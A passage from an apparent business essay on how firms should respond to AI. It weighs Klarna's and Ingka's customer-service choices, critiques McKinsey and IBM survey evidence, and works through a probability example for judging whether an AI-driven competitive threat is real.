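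Klarna could change course fairly cheaply because it had shrunk gradually and kept its outside customer service agents. A company that had dismissed all its agents would have had to recruit and train thousands of people while its customers waited.

Ingka, which runs most Ikea stores, made a more cautious choice. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*, its chatbot could handle about 47 percent of customer enquiries, and it retrained many of its customer-service staff as interior design advisers instead of cutting about 8,500 jobs. Its design business brought in €1.3 billion in 2024, though that figure doesn't show how much the retrained staff contributed. IBTimes UK also cites a CNBC report that about half of companies that replaced employees with AI later went through a costly reversal. This is weak evidence unless we know which companies CNBC's figure covers.

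### Which firms adapt

McKinsey ran its survey in May and June 2026, with 1,719 respondents in 97 countries. The firm sells advice on adopting AI, and two of the survey's four authors lead its AI business, so both the firm and those two authors have an interest in finding that AI can pay and that most firms need help to make it pay.

The share of organizations using AI agents beyond the trial stage rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year among those with revenue above $1 billion, but stayed at 22 percent among smaller ones. Only 37 percent of all respondents said AI had contributed anything to operating profit, compared with 39 percent in 2025, according to IT Brief Australia. With samples of this size, the two-point difference could easily be chance.

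The profit figure covers firms of every size, so it does not show that large firms gained nothing from their agents. Only 36 percent of respondents worked for large organizations. If the share of large firms seeing a profit effect had risen by five percentage points, the overall figure would have risen by less than two points, too little for the survey to detect. The figure also counts firms that report any effect, whatever its size, so it would miss larger gains at firms that already had some.

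Tinkoff and colleagues report that 6 percent of survey respondents credit AI with at least 5 percent of operating profit and describe its value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of these "high performers" had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the rest. This fits the view that buying AI tools is not enough. But the group has only 92 members, and their success may have encouraged them to redesign more. The survey also measures adoption, and a firm can adopt AI successfully and still respond slowly to an unexpected rival.

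In 2025, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their organization's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 percent reported that it had. A firm that cut staff because of such expectations would often have cut too early.

Other survey evidence supports the same conclusion. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, cites an IBM survey in which only one AI project in four delivered the promised return. IBM sells AI systems and consulting, so it too benefits if firms decide they need help.

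### Telling a real threat from a market scare

Suppose only one scare in 20 is real. In the example of preparing in stages, spending the last $1.6 million to save $20 million is worthwhile if the chance that the threat is real exceeds 8 percent. The firm should therefore ignore a scare about which it knows nothing more. Now suppose real threats pass a particular test 80 percent of the time and empty ones 20 percent. A pass multiplies the odds by four:

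(1 / 19) × 4 ≈ 0.21, or a probability of about 17 percent.

One pass is enough to justify the spending. Three passes would raise the probability to about 77 percent if the tests were independent, but a firm that insisted on all three would miss nearly half of the real threats and might run out of time waiting for the results.

One test is whether customers in the same market are paying for the product and renewing their contracts. Algorhythm would apparently have failed this test in America at the time of the freight sell-off. The seller also has to be able to sustain the price. OpenClaw looked cheap to run until Anthropic changed its terms.

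A firm can often run its own independent test quickly when anyone can use the product, as with DeepSeek's R1. It can give the new system 100 jobs it has already finished and have staff grade the results without telling them which came from AI. If 80 of the system's results are good enough, its true success rate is probably between about 71 and 87 percent. That rate may worry a firm that sells routine work, but not one whose customers pay it to avoid mistakes.

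Results should also hold up over a longer period and when other people repeat the test. Others could not reproduce Reflection 70B's results. The number of requests a chatbot handles is a poor measure of whether customers got what they needed. Before letting experienced staff go, a firm should track for several months how often customers come back with the same problem and how many customers leave.
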